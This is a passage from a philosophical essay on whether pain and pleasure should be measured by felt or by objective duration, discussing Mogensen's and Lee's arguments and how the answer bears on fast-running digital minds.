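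Mogensen objects that a mind could be conscious continuously, without any frames. We would then have to say that its pain contained no frames, infinitely many, or just one. If it contained one, eight hours of unbroken pain would be no worse for this mind than one second of it. So we need a reason to think that the number of frames in an experience matters.

One possible reason is that more frames reveal more detail. Suppose a pain has an intensity of 8 for one moment and 2 for the next, and its badness at each moment is the square of its intensity. Someone who feels the two moments separately suffers 64 + 4 = 68 units of badness. Someone whose slower perception blurs them, so that she feels the average intensity of 5 in both moments, suffers 25 + 25 = 50. But we don't know that slower perception averages pain in this way, and a steady pain or pleasure has no detail to reveal.

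### Pain with gaps in it

Mogensen also suggests that frames might be short bursts of experience separated by unconscious gaps. When time seems to slow down, the bursts might come closer together, so that pain fills more of each second. If each burst lasts *x* and each gap lasts *y*, pain fills *x* / (*x* + *y*) of the time. At most, the gaps disappear and pain fills all of the time, which is an increase by a factor of (*x* + *y*) / *x*, or 1 + *y*/*x*.

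Suppose that a percept lasts 100 ms and the gap after it lasts 300 ms.

| Gap between percepts | Percepts per second | Pain in each second | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ms | 2.5 | 250 ms | 1 |
| 100 ms | 5 | 500 ms | 2 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 ms | 4 |

The pain can become at most four times as bad, however slowly time seems to pass. Nobody knows the true values of *x* and *y*. If percepts lasted 1 ms and came every 400 ms, the limit would be 400 times. For the limit to reach a million times, a percept would have to fill only 0.4 microseconds of every 400 ms.

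The calculation also assumes that percepts stay the same length as they become more frequent, and Mogensen knows of no evidence for this. In a machine that ran the whole process a million times faster, percepts and the gaps between them would both be a million times shorter, so pain or pleasure would fill the same share of each second and there would be no gain. More importantly, Mogensen points out that this explanation doesn't support felt duration. The extra pain is worse because it takes up more time by the clock.

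A critic could reply that percepts might have no duration, as some versions of the snapshot view hold. Their lengths would then add up to zero, however much they hurt, so we would have to count them instead. Twice as many percepts would mean twice as much pain, with no upper limit. But counting gives no sensible way to compare this mind with one whose pain is continuous. Someone who believes in instantaneous experiences could also hold that they follow one another without gaps, in which case a longer pain would fill more time, as it ordinarily does.

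### Whether Simone's fast life is as good as her slow one

The quantum account may be wrong, or Mogensen may have missed a better one. The thought experiment about Simone seems to support felt duration even without a theory of what felt duration is. Mogensen considers two ways to defend the claim that all of Simone's simulated lives are equally good.

One defence starts from the idea that the copies can't tell their lives apart. But to compare two lives, we must decide which moments correspond. If we match moments by the clock, then half an hour into the simulation the fast copy may be middle-aged while the slow copy is still a newborn, so their experiences are very different. If we match them by stage of life, we have already assumed that felt time is the right measure. A fairer test might be whether there is *any* way to pair the moments so that nobody could tell the two in each pair apart.

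Mogensen rejects this test with a simpler case. A mind exists for one second, in constant pain, with a memory that reaches back only a few milliseconds. In a second version, the same mind exists for two seconds, with exactly the same pain at every moment. We can match each time *t* in the short pain with 2*t* in the long one, so that 0.3 seconds corresponds to 0.6 seconds. The matched moments feel the same, but the two-second pain is surely worse. Experiences can therefore pass the test without being equally good or bad.

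This is a good objection to the test, but it doesn't settle Simone's case. If staying in pain requires fresh brain activity, two seconds of pain involve twice as much activity as one, whereas Simone's fast and slow copies go through the same amount. Someone who thinks that value depends on the amount of processing could agree that the two-second pain is worse and still think that Simone's lives are equally good.

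The second defence is that every copy runs the same program, and Turing's model of computation leaves out clock time. Mogensen thinks it is a mistake to infer from this that time is irrelevant to welfare. Critics of computational theories treat the omission as a defect, and defenders usually answer that they can add assumptions about how long the brain takes to perform each operation. Experience also unfolds in time, so a model without time is probably incomplete.

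One version of the argument doesn't mention computation. Imagine two brains that go through the same physical events, except that one goes through them twice as fast, with signals travelling at double the speed and half as much time between firings. It is hard to believe that the slower brain's pleasure is worth twice as much. If it were, someone could double a happy person's welfare by slowing her and her surroundings to half speed, although she would notice no improvement.

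Mogensen's point about models applies here too, since the phrase "the same events" leaves out how long the events last, which is what is in dispute. But this only removes an argument for treating the brains alike. It doesn't show that the slower one is better off, and Mogensen's paper gives no positive argument for measuring pleasure by objective duration. The matched brains remain a serious difficulty for anyone who measures it that way. Anyone who measures pleasure by the amount of processing avoids this difficulty, but has to say which processing counts and why more of it makes a pleasure better.

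### Whether pleasure has a length of its own

Lee uses a similar pairing of moments to reach a more radical conclusion. He compares two people, Quickly and Slowly. A two-second sound seems as long to Quickly as a one-second sound seems to Slowly, so time seems to pass faster for Quickly. Both feel pain of the same constant intensity for five minutes. At every moment their pains feel the same, and on Lee's atomic view a long experience has no feel beyond that of the short experiences in it. He concludes that the pains themselves do not differ, even though Slowly may remember the pain as longer.

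The same reasoning applies to one person's pains of different lengths. We can match each moment *t* of a five-minute pain with moment 3*t* of a fifteen-minute pain. Lee doesn't think objective duration is part of what a pain is like, so he sees no difference in experience between these pains either. The only felt duration left is how long the pain later seems to have lasted. That can't be what makes long pains bad, because a drug that made you remember an hour of agony as a minute would hardly make the agony acceptable.

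Lee accepts that this leaves our preference for shorter pains without an obvious justification. It is also a problem for hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain matter, because hedonists need to add up amounts of both.

However, two experiences can differ in amount without differing in what they are like. If two people have identical headaches, each feels the same as she would if she were the only one with a headache, but two headaches are worse than one. Similarly, fifteen minutes of pain could be worse than five because there is more of it, even if no moment feels any different. So Lee's argument gives hedonists a reason to look for a measure outside the experience. Clock time is the obvious candidate, but the amount of processing is another.

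### One second on a very fast machine

Suppose the fast machine runs for one second with no pause between cycles, and somebody feels all 3.3 million of them. Each cycle counts as 300 milliseconds of pleasure on the felt measure and 300 nanoseconds on the objective measure.

| What runs for one second | Felt duration | Objective duration |
|---|---|---|
| One process at brain speed | 1 second | 1 second |
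| The fast machine | About 1,000,000 seconds | 1 second |
| The fast machine, if each reset takes as long as a cycle | About 500,000 seconds | Half a second |
| A million separate processes at brain speed | 1,000,000 seconds | 1,000,000 seconds |

If the felt measure is right, the fast machine produces a million seconds' worth of pleasure, or about eleven and a half days. Someone who gave that measure only a 1% chance of being right might still expect about 10,000 seconds' worth. But averaging moral theories like this is controversial, especially when a theory we think unlikely determines the result.

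Even if a pleasure's worth depends on how long it feels, running digital minds faster may not save resources. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that doubling a digital mind's speed would take close to twice the hardware, up to speeds well beyond a human's. Within that range, the same hardware could instead run many slower minds with about the same total felt time. If worth depends on objective duration, the slower minds would be far better.

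The operator of a very fast processor could let a million minds take turns on it, each progressing at brain speed. On the objective measure, the value of this arrangement depends on whether an experience continues while a mind waits for its next turn, which is the puzzle about paused computations that Campero and colleagues discuss. If it does, the processor could produce a million seconds of pleasure every second, but if nobody feels anything while waiting, it could produce at most one. The same uncertainty affects Simone's case. If her slow copy's computer only waits longer between steps, and she feels nothing during the waits, both of her lives contain the same amount of experience by the clock.

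On the objective measure, making the pleasure faster brings no gain, even if somebody feels all 3.3 million cycles, because together they last one second, the same as a single one-second pleasure. A designer who accepted this measure would do better to build more machines or make the pleasure more intense. If a machine could stay in a pleasant state without repeating the steps that led to it, the designer would have no reason to use cycles.
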